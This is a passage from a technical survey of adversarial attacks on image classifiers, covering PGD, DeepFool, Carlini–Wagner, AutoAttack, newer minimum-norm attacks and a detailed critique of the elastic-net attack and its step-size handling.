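Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the cube, but at very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. Many later defences seemed to resist PGD and then failed against other gradient attacks, but often because the testers had run PGD with a poor step size or loss, and such failures are weak evidence against the conjecture.

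### How p affects single-step training

Adversarial training against FGSM takes far less computation than training against PGD, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network continues to resist FGSM while its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops towards zero. This happens mostly under L-infinity, and Mehouachi and Jabari used their formula to study what happens between L2 and L-infinity.

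With a budget of 8/255, training at p = 2 or 4 was stable, but accuracy under 50-step PGD was only 20% to 40%. At p = 32 and above, robustness was higher at first and then collapsed. Training on CIFAR-10 could use p of about 16 to 32 without collapsing, while training on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, failed from p = 16 upward.

This is partly because the same ε allows much smaller perturbations at low p. On CIFAR-10, the L2 norm of the largest perturbation at p = 4 is 13% of that at L-infinity, and at p = 2 it is under 2%. Training on such small changes gives a network less to overfit to, but also does less to make it robust.

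Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to concentrated gradients. In their CIFAR-10 run, the participation ratio fell sharply just as the collapse began, meaning that the sign step pointed further and further from the gradient. To prevent this, they choose p separately for each image, lowering it when the gradient is concentrated, so that the angle between the training step and the L2 step shrinks by a set 1% to 10%. On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, robust accuracy was 0.08% after plain FGSM training, 17.12% with the best noise-based variant and 19.79% with the adaptive method. At 2/255, where nothing collapsed, the adaptive method had no advantage over FGSM. The competing figures come from an earlier paper, so small differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. The adaptive method prevents the collapse, but because lowering p also shortens the perturbation, the results don't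 isolate concentration as the cause.

### DeepFool

An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation can use the same linear approximation in reverse. Suppose the correct class's score leads another class's score by a margin of 0.75, and the attacker can reduce this margin at the rates g = (4, 2, −1, 0.5). The budget needed to close the margin is 0.75 divided by the dual norm of g. This gives a budget of 0.1 under L-infinity, 0.163 under L2 and 0.1875 under L1.

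Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this calculation into an attack. For each wrong class k, DeepFool computes the gap f′ₖ between the scores of class k and the original class, and the gradient w′ₖ of that gap. The estimated L2 distance to the boundary with class k is |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖₂. The attack picks the nearest boundary and moves straight to it with the step

r = (|f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖₂²) · w′ₖ

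The real boundary is curved, so the step usually doesn't land exactly on it. DeepFool repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes, then multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to make sure the image crosses the boundary. For L-infinity, the distance becomes |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖₁, and the step is that distance times sign(w′ₖ).

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations were about five times smaller than FGSM's on average, and more than ten times smaller on ImageNet. The comparison favours DeepFool, because they measured both in L2, which FGSM does not minimise. They also used one ε for FGSM on each network, large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images, so most images were changed more than was necessary. In a fairer comparison, with the original L2 attack by Szegedy and colleagues, DeepFool's perturbations were slightly smaller. On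 one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the earlier attack took more than 50.

DeepFool counts any wrong label as a success and does not search for a closer boundary after crossing one. Its perturbations are therefore often much larger than those a longer search can find.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner designed such a search in 2016. For a target class t, their L2 attack minimises

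‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second pushes the image towards class t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The function f is a margin between logits Z:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

If the target's logit is 3 and the highest other logit is 7, f is 4. It falls to zero when the two logits are equal. With the confidence parameter κ at 0, f cannot fall below zero, so the optimiser then reduces only the distance, and the image settles at the decision boundary. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target's logit is 20 above the highest other logit. This makes the perturbation larger, but the image is more likely to fool other networks as well.

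Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for the loss f, and the worst produced average perturbations about three times as large as the best. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, was among the worst. They attribute the differences to the difficulty of finding one value of c, the weight on f, that works throughout the search. For one of the losses they rejected, the average gradient was about half a million times larger at the closest adversarial example than at the original image. A c large enough to start the search then gave distance too little influence later on. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so a loss based on them can use the same c throughout.

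The attack finds c by binary search, raising it when the optimiser fails to reach class t and lowering it when the optimiser succeeds. Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with up to 10,000 optimiser steps in each. They report that the smallest successful c gives a perturbation within 5% of the best in 70% of cases.

To respect the pixel box, the attack optimises a new variable w in place of δ:

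x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image, so the optimiser never has to clip. With clipping inside the objective, the optimiser can get stuck, because a value far outside the valid range has zero gradient. In their tests on MNIST, however, projecting back into the valid range after each step gave perturbations about as small as the tanh variable did, and the choice of f mattered much more.

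The attack found smaller perturbations than DeepFool did. With the easiest target class for each image, their average L2 norm was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. But the attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks.

Using logits also defeated defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation makes the logits roughly 100 times larger. The softmax then returns probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounds to zero, which stops attacks that follow it. This is called gradient masking: the gradient becomes useless, although damaging perturbations still exist. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image, and distillation raised the average L2 norm it needed on CIFAR-10 only from 0.33 to 0.60. The elastic-net attack uses the same margin loss and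 search over c and adds an L1 term to the distance.

### Why L-infinity needs a different penalty

Replacing ‖δ‖₂² with ‖δ‖∞ in the same formula works badly, because the L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change. Suppose two changes are 0.5 and 0.499. The penalty's gradient reduces the 0.5 but doesn't affect the 0.499, which can then grow. At the next step the second change is the larger one, and the optimiser can keep alternating between them without making progress.

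Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ, by minimising

c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The attack shrinks all changes larger than a threshold τ together. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever the optimiser gets every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current perturbation. If the optimiser fails, the attack stops.

Under L-infinity, Carlini and Wagner's attack improved on existing methods much less than it did under L2. For random targets on CIFAR-10, its average L-infinity norm was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for repeated sign steps, and the sign steps did slightly better on the easiest targets. On ImageNet, their averages suggest that producing a chosen label often takes more than flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, although they write that this is enough for any label. Flipping that bit changes an 8-bit pixel value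 by 0.004, which matches their average for untargeted attacks, but random targets took 0.006 and the least likely class took 0.01.

### AutoAttack

By 2020 there were many attacks but no agreed way to run them, and a defence could look strong because its designers had tuned the attack badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the tester to choose. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

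Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. This lets it explore the ball with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

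One version of APGD maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which Croce and Hein designed to resist a simple form of gradient masking. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves every label unchanged, but it can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero, and it makes the Carlini–Wagner margin 100 times larger. The DLR loss divides the margin by another difference between logits:

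DLR = −(Z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

With logits of 10, 7 and 4, where the first belongs to the correct class, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged. AutoAttack runs a targeted form of this loss against nine wrong classes, one at a time.

The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm method that, like DeepFool, uses a linear approximation of the boundary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) adds random restarts at half the distance of the best perturbation found so far. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and observes the network's scores. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

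Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. On the 43 deterministic models trained for L-infinity, switching from cross-entropy to the DLR loss improved the attack more than APGD's automatic step size did. The best standard PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. APGD with the same loss lowered this to 54.00%, and APGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%. For models trained under L2, the choice of loss made little difference.

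### Newer minimum-norm attacks

The Carlini–Wagner attack has to repeat its optimisation for every value of c. Later minimum-norm attacks avoid this by adjusting the size of the perturbation during a single run.

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues published in 2019, looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that fools the network. It takes the perturbation's direction from the gradient and sets its length separately. When the current image fools the network, DDN shortens the perturbation by a small percentage, and when it doesn't, DDN lengthens it. The image soon moves back and forth across the decision boundary, at points progressively closer to the original.

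The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it as two alternating steps. One shrinks the limit on the perturbation's size as long as the image fools the network, and the other updates the perturbation within the current limit. FMN begins with no limit so that it can cross the decision boundary before it starts shrinking the perturbation. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which introduced FMN, reports consistently smaller perturbations than competing attacks under L0 and L1, but comparable ones under L2 and L-infinity.

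*PDPGD* (2021) returns to the Carlini–Wagner trade-off between distance and misclassification. The attack updates the trade-off constant c and the perturbation together, so it needs no outer search over c. It also replaces the gradient of the norm with a proximal step, which solves a small problem involving the norm exactly. This avoids the oscillation that Carlini and Wagner encountered under L-infinity. PDGD, a simpler version for L2, omits the proximal step.

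Scionis and colleagues built APGD-min, the newest of these attacks, from Auto-PGD in 2026. It estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the dual norm of the gradient, as DeepFool does, and uses this estimate as its first budget. It then shrinks the budget towards the size of the best perturbation after each success and expands it after each failure.

### Which attacks come closest to the best known result

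Nobody knows the true smallest perturbation for most images, so Scionis and colleagues compare attacks against the smallest perturbation that any attack in a large pool found for each image. The sizes of these perturbations give a curve they call the attack frontier. An attack's optimality is 100% if its curve matches the frontier, and it falls as the area between the two curves grows.

They then looked for the best combination of attacks within a limited number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. Their greedy procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the queries that bring the largest gain in optimality per query. It can use them for a basic run, random restarts or runs aimed at particular wrong classes. They built the ensembles on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. The table shows how many queries per image each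 attack received in the smallest and largest ensembles.

| Attack | L2, 4,000 queries | L2, 12,000 queries | L-infinity, 4,000 queries | L-infinity, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-min, DLR loss | 1,100 | 1,800 | 2,400 | 4,300 |
| APGD-min, cross-entropy | 500 | 1,100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| PDGD (L2 only) | 1,400 | 6,100 | – | – |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |
| ALMA (L1 and L2 only) | 1,000 | 3,000 | – | – |
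| FMN | 0 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |

ALMA also adjusts the trade-off between distance and misclassification as it runs. Under L2, attacks based on this trade-off received three quarters of the largest budget. Under L-infinity, APGD-min received 80% of the smallest budget and 63% of the largest. DDN was available for L2 but received no queries. It could still be effective on its own, because the procedure only counts an attack's perturbations if they are smaller than those the ensemble already has.

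AutoAttack comes very close to the frontier under L-infinity, with an average optimality of 99.2% over the 13 test networks. Its average under L2 is 97.1%. The 12,000-query ensemble averages 99.6% under both norms. The measure slightly favours the ensembles, because they consist of attacks from the pool that defines the frontier and AutoAttack does not. Scionis and colleagues also had to piece together AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets.

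A comparison at the standard budgets avoids both problems. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack is slightly stronger, with robust accuracies 0.2 percentage points lower on average. Under L2, the large ensemble matches or beats it on all 13 networks, by 1.5 points on average. The largest gap is on an ImageNet network whose robust accuracy is 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Published L-infinity figures from AutoAttack are therefore unlikely to fall much under today's gradient attacks, while L2 figures on ImageNet may be several points too high. The ensembles rely entirely on gradients, so AutoAttack's Square Attack is still a useful check on defences that may mask gradients.

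### What the perturbations look like

A single L-infinity step changes every value with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. A patch of clear sky changes as much as the bird in front of it, so the perturbation looks like fine, even noise over the whole picture. The pattern is different on an MNIST digit because black pixels are already at the bottom of the valid pixel range and can only become brighter. The background stays black where the step would darken it and turns grey where the step brightens it, so it looks speckled.

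An L2 step changes each value in proportion to its gradient, so the perturbation is strong in some places and faint in others. If the label depends mainly on the object, the changes concentrate around the object and the background stays almost the same. But the L2 limit doesn't distinguish objects from background, so if a network relies on the surrounding water to recognise a ship, an L2 attack will change the water.

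For the classifier of threes and sevens, the best L2 perturbation is proportional to the weights, so pixels with small weights hardly change. The best L-infinity perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person would not readily connect the resulting pattern with the difference between a three and a seven.

Longer searches don't make the changes more meaningful to people. Carlini and Wagner started from an all-black image and searched for the smallest change, measured by L0, L2 or L-infinity, that would make their network classify it as each of the ten digits. None of the resulting images looked like the digit the network assigned.

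## The elastic-net attack step by step

The Carlini–Wagner attack penalises the square of each change, which is almost zero for very small changes. It therefore changes almost any value with a non-zero gradient a little, spreading the perturbation over much of the image. The elastic-net attack, or EAD, adds an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each change, so the attack leaves values that barely affect the logits unchanged. Chen, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *EAD* (2017) because almost all attacks at the time measured distortion in L2 or L-infinity, although L1 was already a standard tool in image restoration and signal recovery.

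### From regression to attacks

The elastic net comes from statistics. A regression predicts an outcome from measurements, called predictors, by giving each one a coefficient. When there are more predictors than observations, many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, and statisticians choose among them by penalising large coefficients. The lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares, which shrinks them all but sets almost none to zero.

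Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, used both penalties at once:

minimise f(z) + λ₁‖z‖₁ + λ₂‖z‖₂² over z

where z is the vector of coefficients and f(z) measures how badly they fit the data. They found that the result is about as sparse as the lasso's and often predicts better. Strongly correlated predictors also tend to enter or leave the model together.

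EAD puts the perturbation in place of the coefficients and the attacker's loss in place of the fit:

minimise c · f(x + δ, t) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here f is the Carlini–Wagner logit margin for target class t, and c is the weight that the Carlini–Wagner binary search adjusts. The squared L2 term has a fixed weight of 1, so β alone sets the balance between the L1 and L2 terms. When β = 0, the objective is the same as Carlini and Wagner's.

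The grouping of correlated predictors has a counterpart in images. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. A pure L1 penalty is the same whether the attacker puts the whole change into one pixel or divides it between them in any proportion. Adding the squared term makes the penalty smallest when the change is split evenly.

### What the objective does to a linear loss

The effect of β is easiest to see if f is linear near the image. Let g be the rates at which f falls as each value increases, so that f(x + δ) = f(x) − g·δ. Ignoring the pixel box, the objective then splits into a separate problem for each value:

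minimise −c gᵢδᵢ + β|δᵢ| + δᵢ² over δᵢ

Take a positive gᵢ. For a positive change, the slope of this expression is −cgᵢ + β + 2δᵢ, which is zero at δᵢ = (cgᵢ − β)/2. If cgᵢ is no larger than β, the expression rises from the start and the best change is none. A negative gᵢ gives the mirror image, so for every value

δᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(c|gᵢ| − β, 0) / 2

This is soft thresholding, which subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each entry and sets to zero any entry smaller than that amount. With g = (4, 2, −1, 0.5) and c = β = 0.1, the sizes c|gᵢ| are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Subtracting 0.1 leaves 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, and halving these gives δ = (0.15, 0.05, 0, 0), so two of the four values change.

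This perturbation lowers f by 4 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.7. The table compares it with two others that lower f by the same amount, one with the smallest possible squared L2 penalty and one with the smallest possible L1 penalty.

| Penalty | Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 only | (0.132, 0.066, −0.033, 0.016) | 0.247 | 0.152 | 0.132 |
| Elastic net, β = 0.1 | (0.15, 0.05, 0, 0) | 0.200 | 0.158 | 0.150 |
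| L1 only | (0.175, 0, 0, 0) | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The elastic net gets more than half of the possible saving in L1 for a 4% increase in L2.

A value changes only if |gᵢ| exceeds β/c, so the cut-off depends on c as well as β. An image that is hard to push into the target class needs a larger c, which lowers the cut-off and lets more values change. The same β can therefore change very few values in one image and many more in another.

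### The algorithm

A real network is not linear, so EAD has to search for the perturbation iteratively. Ordinary gradient descent handles the L1 term badly. The slope of β|δᵢ| is β above zero and −β below it, however close δᵢ is to zero, so the optimiser keeps stepping over zero and rarely lands on it. EAD uses the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), a standard method for objectives with an L1 term. It applies gradient descent to the smooth part of the objective, c·f + ‖δ‖₂², and handles the L1 term by soft thresholding.

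The search keeps a candidate image u and a working image v, both of which start as the original image x. Iteration k, counting from zero, does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the smooth part at v.
2. Move v against that gradient by a step of size α, which gives an image z.
3. Compare each value of z with the original. If the two differ by β or less, restore the original value. Otherwise move the value β closer to the original, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1. The result is the new candidate.
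4. Set v to the new candidate plus k/(k + 3) times the difference between the new candidate and the previous one.

Suppose β is 0.01 and a value was originally 0.5. If the gradient step takes it to 0.53, the third step pulls it back to 0.52. If the gradient step takes it to 0.505, the third step returns it to 0.5. A value that started at 0.98 and reached 1.05 shrinks to 1.04 and is then clipped to 1. Shrinking and then clipping gives the exact optimum for the L1 term and the pixel box together, because each value is a separate convex problem in one variable.

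The fourth step adds momentum, which carries the search further in the direction it has been moving. The factor k/(k + 3) rises from 0 at the first iteration to 0.5 at k = 3 and 0.97 at k = 97. ISTA with momentum is called fast ISTA, or FISTA.

Chen and colleagues tried nine values of c per image and ran 1,000 iterations for each, or 9,000 gradients per image. Their code starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by ten until the attack first succeeds. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. If the first success comes at c = 1, in the fourth round, five rounds remain to search between 0.1 and 1.

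The attack chooses its final answer from the candidates that the network assigns to the target class, using one of two rules. The elastic-net rule takes the candidate with the lowest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the L1 rule takes the one with the smallest L1 norm. The search is the same under both. A later code collection, *Adversarial Survey* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), includes the attack as written by Yash Sharma, one of EAD's inventors. In the code comments, Sharma recommends the L1 rule as the primary attack for testing defences.

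### The missing step size

In the third step of the algorithm, EAD shrinks a value by β, while the textbook method would shrink it by αβ. A gradient step of size α moves a value by α times the slope of the smooth part, so a step of the same size should also multiply the L1 penalty's slope, β, by α.

The gap is visible in the supplement's proof that the update is correct. Chen and colleagues define the operation that handles the L1 term with a penalty of β, and correctly show that its solution is soft thresholding by β followed by clipping. They then apply the operation after a gradient step of size α, but the standard method requires a penalty of αβ there. The two penalties are equal only if α is 1, and the experiments started with α = 0.01.

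This is not just a slip in the write-up, since the code does the same. Sharma's version shrinks by β and lets the step size fall as

α = 0.01 · √(1 − k/K)

where K is the number of iterations. Torchattacks, a widely available library of attacks, uses the same threshold and the same formula, though with 100 iterations by default instead of 1,000. It also begins each new value of c from the image where the previous search stopped, whereas Sharma's code returns to the original.

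A changed value can settle only where the gradient step and the shrinkage cancel, which happens when the slope of the smooth part is β/α. The search therefore behaves as if the L1 weight were β/α, which is at least 100 times the stated β. With β = 0.001, the effective weight is 0.1 at the start, 0.14 halfway through, 0.32 after 90% of the iterations and 1 after 99%. By the end, the gradient steps are close to zero, but the shrinkage still moves every changed value back toward the original by 0.001 per iteration.

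In the linear example, with c = β = 0.1, the correct solution changes two values, but the algorithm with a step size of 0.01 would change none. The largest gradient step is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, far below the threshold of 0.1, so every value returns to where it started. The next iteration starts from the same image with a slightly smaller step, so it changes nothing either. To lower f by 0.7, c would have to be about 2.6, and only the first value would change, by 0.175. This is the pure L1 answer from the table, and its elastic-net distortion is 0.048, compared with the optimal 0.045.

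None of this invalidates the adversarial examples, since each is an actual image that the network misclassifies and its distortion can be measured directly. But the β in the paper is not the weight in the stated objective, so someone who puts the same β into a textbook solver will get a much denser perturbation. The effective weight for a given β can also differ between runs of EAD, because it depends on the step size. The example commands for ImageNet in *Adversarial Survey* start with a step size of 0.001, which makes the effective weight ten times larger for the same β.

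### Varying β, and the trouble with tanh

Chen and colleagues first tested how β affects the perturbation. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified MNIST test digits on a network from Carlini and Wagner's code, with a random wrong class as the target. They compared EAD, under the elastic-net rule, with a simpler approach. The simpler approach keeps Carlini and Wagner's tanh variable, adds the L1 term to the objective and minimises it with Adam, a common gradient-based optimiser. Both approaches succeeded on every digit. The table gives the average distortions.

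| β | EAD: L1 | EAD: L2 | EAD: L-infinity | tanh: L1 | tanh: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 1.95 | 0.51 | 22.46 | 1.97 |
| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 1.95 | 0.52 | 23.11 | 2.01 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 22.42 | 1.98 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.40 | 0.85 | 22.27 | 2.03 |

Under EAD, the L1 norm falls by 40% as β rises to 0.01, while the largest change to any single pixel grows until, in a typical perturbation, it covers most of the range from black to white. Raising β further to 0.05 lowers the L1 norm only to 13.38 and raises the L2 norm to 2.71. On CIFAR-10, too large a β can even increase the L1 norm, which under the L1 rule was 5.15 at β = 0.005 and 6.57 at β = 0.05.

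Changing β made almost no difference on MNIST when the attack used the tanh variable. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the corner in the L1 penalty, which general-purpose optimisers handle inefficiently. Soft thresholding, the usual remedy, has a simple formula when the attack optimises δ directly, but that formula no longer applies once δ is a tanh function of another variable.

Both points are sound, but the missing step size probably explains more of the difference. At β = 0.01, the unpenalised perturbations in the first row have an elastic-net distortion of roughly 0.01 × 22.63 + 1.953² = 4.04. The L1 term contributes only 6% of this, so an optimiser that minimised the objective exactly would change the perturbations very little. EAD's perturbations at β = 0.01 have a distortion of about 5.87, so by the stated objective the attack did much worse with the L1 penalty than without it.

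The order reverses with an L1 weight 100 times larger, as the missing step size would predict. The unpenalised perturbations then score 26.4 and EAD's 19.3. The match is also quite close at the setting used in the rest of the paper, β = 0.001. Of the nine values of β that the researchers tried, it gives the lowest distortion for an L1 weight of 0.1, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. (These figures square the average L2 norm, since the paper does not report the average of the squares, so they are approximate.)

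On CIFAR-10, where individual changes are smaller and the L1 term matters more, β did affect the tanh version. Raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered its L1 norm from 13.6 to 11.5 and its elastic-net distortion from about 0.290 to 0.282. EAD's distortion at that β was about 0.63. A fair test would run the tanh version at a β of 0.1 or more, but the largest that Chen and colleagues report is 0.01. EAD is clearly better at producing sparse perturbations at a given nominal β, but the experiment does not establish that the tanh variable causes the difference.

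### Distortion on three datasets

For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues fixed β at 0.001 and attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. The ImageNet network was Inception-v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. They compared the elastic-net attack with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also used nine searches of 1,000 iterations, and with ten-step gradient attacks for each norm. The table gives the average L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, in that order, for random target classes.

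| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 22.5 / 1.97 / 0.51 | 13.6 / 0.39 / 0.044 | 232 / 0.71 / 0.030 |
| Iterative gradient, L1 | 32.9 / 2.61 / 0.59 | 17.5 / 0.50 / 0.055 | 526 / 1.61 / 0.054 |
| Iterative gradient, L2 | 30.3 / 2.41 / 0.56 | 17.1 / 0.49 / 0.054 | 774 / 2.36 / 0.086 |
| Iterative gradient, L-infinity | 71.4 / 3.47 / 0.23 | 33.3 / 0.68 / 0.018 | 864 / 2.08 / 0.010 |
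| EAD, elastic-net rule | 17.4 / 2.00 / 0.59 | 8.2 / 0.50 / 0.097 | 69 / 1.56 / 0.238 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 14.1 / 2.21 / 0.77 | 6.1 / 0.61 / 0.170 | 41 / 1.60 / 0.293 |

EAD's perturbations have the smallest L1 norm on every dataset, Carlini–Wagner's the smallest L2 norm, and the L-infinity attack's the smallest L-infinity norm. All three attacks reached the target class on every image. The L1 gradient attack did too, except on ImageNet, where its success rate was only 77% (the paper's text gives 100%). One-step gradient attacks did far worse, succeeding on 35% to 52% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and at most 3% of the ImageNet images.

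Chen and colleagues chose β = 0.001 because it cut the L1 norm substantially while keeping the L2 and L-infinity norms comparable to those without the penalty. This is roughly true on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the largest change is more than twice that of Carlini–Wagner, and on ImageNet the L2 norm more than doubles and the largest change grows eightfold. Under the L1 rule, the largest change to any value in an ImageNet image averages 0.29, or 75 of the 255 steps in an image file. A network that withstands every L-infinity perturbation up to the standard 4/255 would have no guarantee against changes this large.

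The researchers also infer that L2 and L-infinity are insufficient for judging robustness, since EAD's examples always succeed even though their perturbations are large in both norms. The success rate can't support this, because an attack that may change an undefended network's input as much as it needs to will nearly always succeed, under any norm. The large difference in kind between the perturbations is better evidence.

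### How many values change

The paper doesn't report how many values each attack changed. The table gives a rough estimate by applying Mehouachi and Jabari's participation ratio, (L1/L2)², to the paper's average perturbation norms. The true number is larger if the changes are uneven in size.

| Attack | MNIST, of 784 | CIFAR-10, of 3,072 | ImageNet, of 268,203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, L1 rule | 41 | 98 | 650 |
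| EAD, elastic-net rule | 76 | 270 | 2,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 130 | 1,200 | 108,000 |
| Iterative gradient, L-infinity | 420 | 2,400 | 173,000 |

On ImageNet, EAD under the L1 rule concentrates its change in about 0.25% of the image, while Carlini–Wagner spreads its change over 40% and the L-infinity attack over 64%. The gap is much narrower on MNIST, where EAD changes about a third as many values as Carlini–Wagner. The count measures only how concentrated the change is, and a perturbation may also contain many changes too small to affect the count.

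The individual changes differ just as much in size. The EAD perturbation on ImageNet is equivalent to about 650 changes, each of 0.06, or 16 steps in an 8-bit file. The Carlini–Wagner perturbation averages 0.0009 per value over the whole image, which is less than a quarter of one step, so rounding to whole steps would erase many of its changes.

### The L1 attack that EAD beat

Chen and colleagues emphasise how far EAD outperforms the existing L1 gradient attack, although that attack was not really an L1 method. Under the elastic-net rule, EAD reduced the L1 norm by 47% on MNIST, 53% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on ImageNet relative to that attack.

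The best L1 step for a linear loss puts the whole budget into the value with the largest gradient. The rival attack divides the gradient by its L1 norm and moves in that direction, which changes every value that has a non-zero gradient. This is the L2 step with its length measured in L1. For g = (4, 2, −1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.4, the step is (0.213, 0.107, −0.053, 0.027) and gains 1.13, while changing only the first value gains 1.6. For a gradient of a given size, the rival's step gains less the more evenly the gradient is spread over a large image.

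The mistake was common at the time. CleverHans, the software library Chen and colleagues used for their gradient attacks, normalises the gradient the same way in the L1 option of a related attack, and so does the code in *Adversarial Survey*.

The results support this. On CIFAR-10, the L1 and L2 gradient attacks produced nearly identical distortions in all three norms. On MNIST, the L1 attack's distortions had a larger L1 norm than the L2 attack's, 32.9 against 30.3. On all three datasets, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which does not use the L1 norm, produced distortions with a smaller L1 norm than the L1 gradient attack did.

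Each run of the L1 attack was also shorter than EAD's, with at most ten steps. For each image, the researchers tried 1,000 perturbation sizes and kept the smallest that worked. This took 10,000 gradient computations, slightly more than EAD used. On ImageNet, the largest L1 size they tried was 1,000. The L2 attack, which moves in the same direction, succeeded on every image with an average L1 norm of 774, and its average for the hardest target classes was 1,326. Some of the L1 attack's failures may therefore be images that needed a perturbation larger than 1,000. Its average of 526 excludes all the failures, so the ImageNet comparison with EAD favors the L1 attack in this one respect.

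Carlini–Wagner is the more informative comparison. Against it, EAD reduced the L1 norm by 23% on MNIST, 40% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet under the elastic-net rule, and by 37%, 55% and 82% under the L1 rule. These reductions are still large, but Carlini–Wagner was designed for a different goal, so we can't tell from them how close EAD comes to the smallest possible L1 perturbation. Later attacks, such as the one Croce and Hein built around sparse steps, are a much harder test.

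### Breaking defensive distillation

The paper's other experiments involve defences, beginning with defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016. The designer first trains a network whose softmax divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature. The designer then uses that network's probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature. After training, the designer sets the second network's temperature back to 1.

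A high temperature flattens the probabilities. With two classes and T = 1, a gap of 5 between the logits gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%. With T = 100, the same gap gives 51.2%, and the network has to learn a gap of about 460 to reach 99%. The gap is still that large when the temperature returns to 1, which masks the gradient.

EAD uses the same margin between logits that let Carlini and Wagner's attack overcome the masking, so one would expect it to work too. Chen and colleagues tested temperatures from 1 to 100 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and EAD always reached the randomly chosen target class. The defence did force the attack to make larger changes. Between T = 1 and T = 100, the average L1 norm under the L1 rule rose from 14.0 to 18.4 on MNIST and from 5.6 to 9.8 on CIFAR-10. For Carlini–Wagner, it rose from 23.3 to 28.0 on MNIST and from 12.5 to 21.5 on CIFAR-10. The attack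 with β = 0 already succeeded on practically every image, so the L1 penalty does not explain why EAD defeats the defence.

### Transfer to a distilled network

A distilled network is harder to fool for an attacker who can't see inside it. Chen and colleagues built adversarial digits on an undefended MNIST network and submitted them to a network distilled at temperature T = 100. They varied the confidence parameter κ, the margin by which the target label's logit must exceed every other logit on the undefended network. The table shows how often the distilled network gave the randomly chosen target label.

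| κ | Carlini–Wagner | EAD, elastic-net rule | EAD, L1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 44.4% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 78.1% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| 40 | 87.4% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
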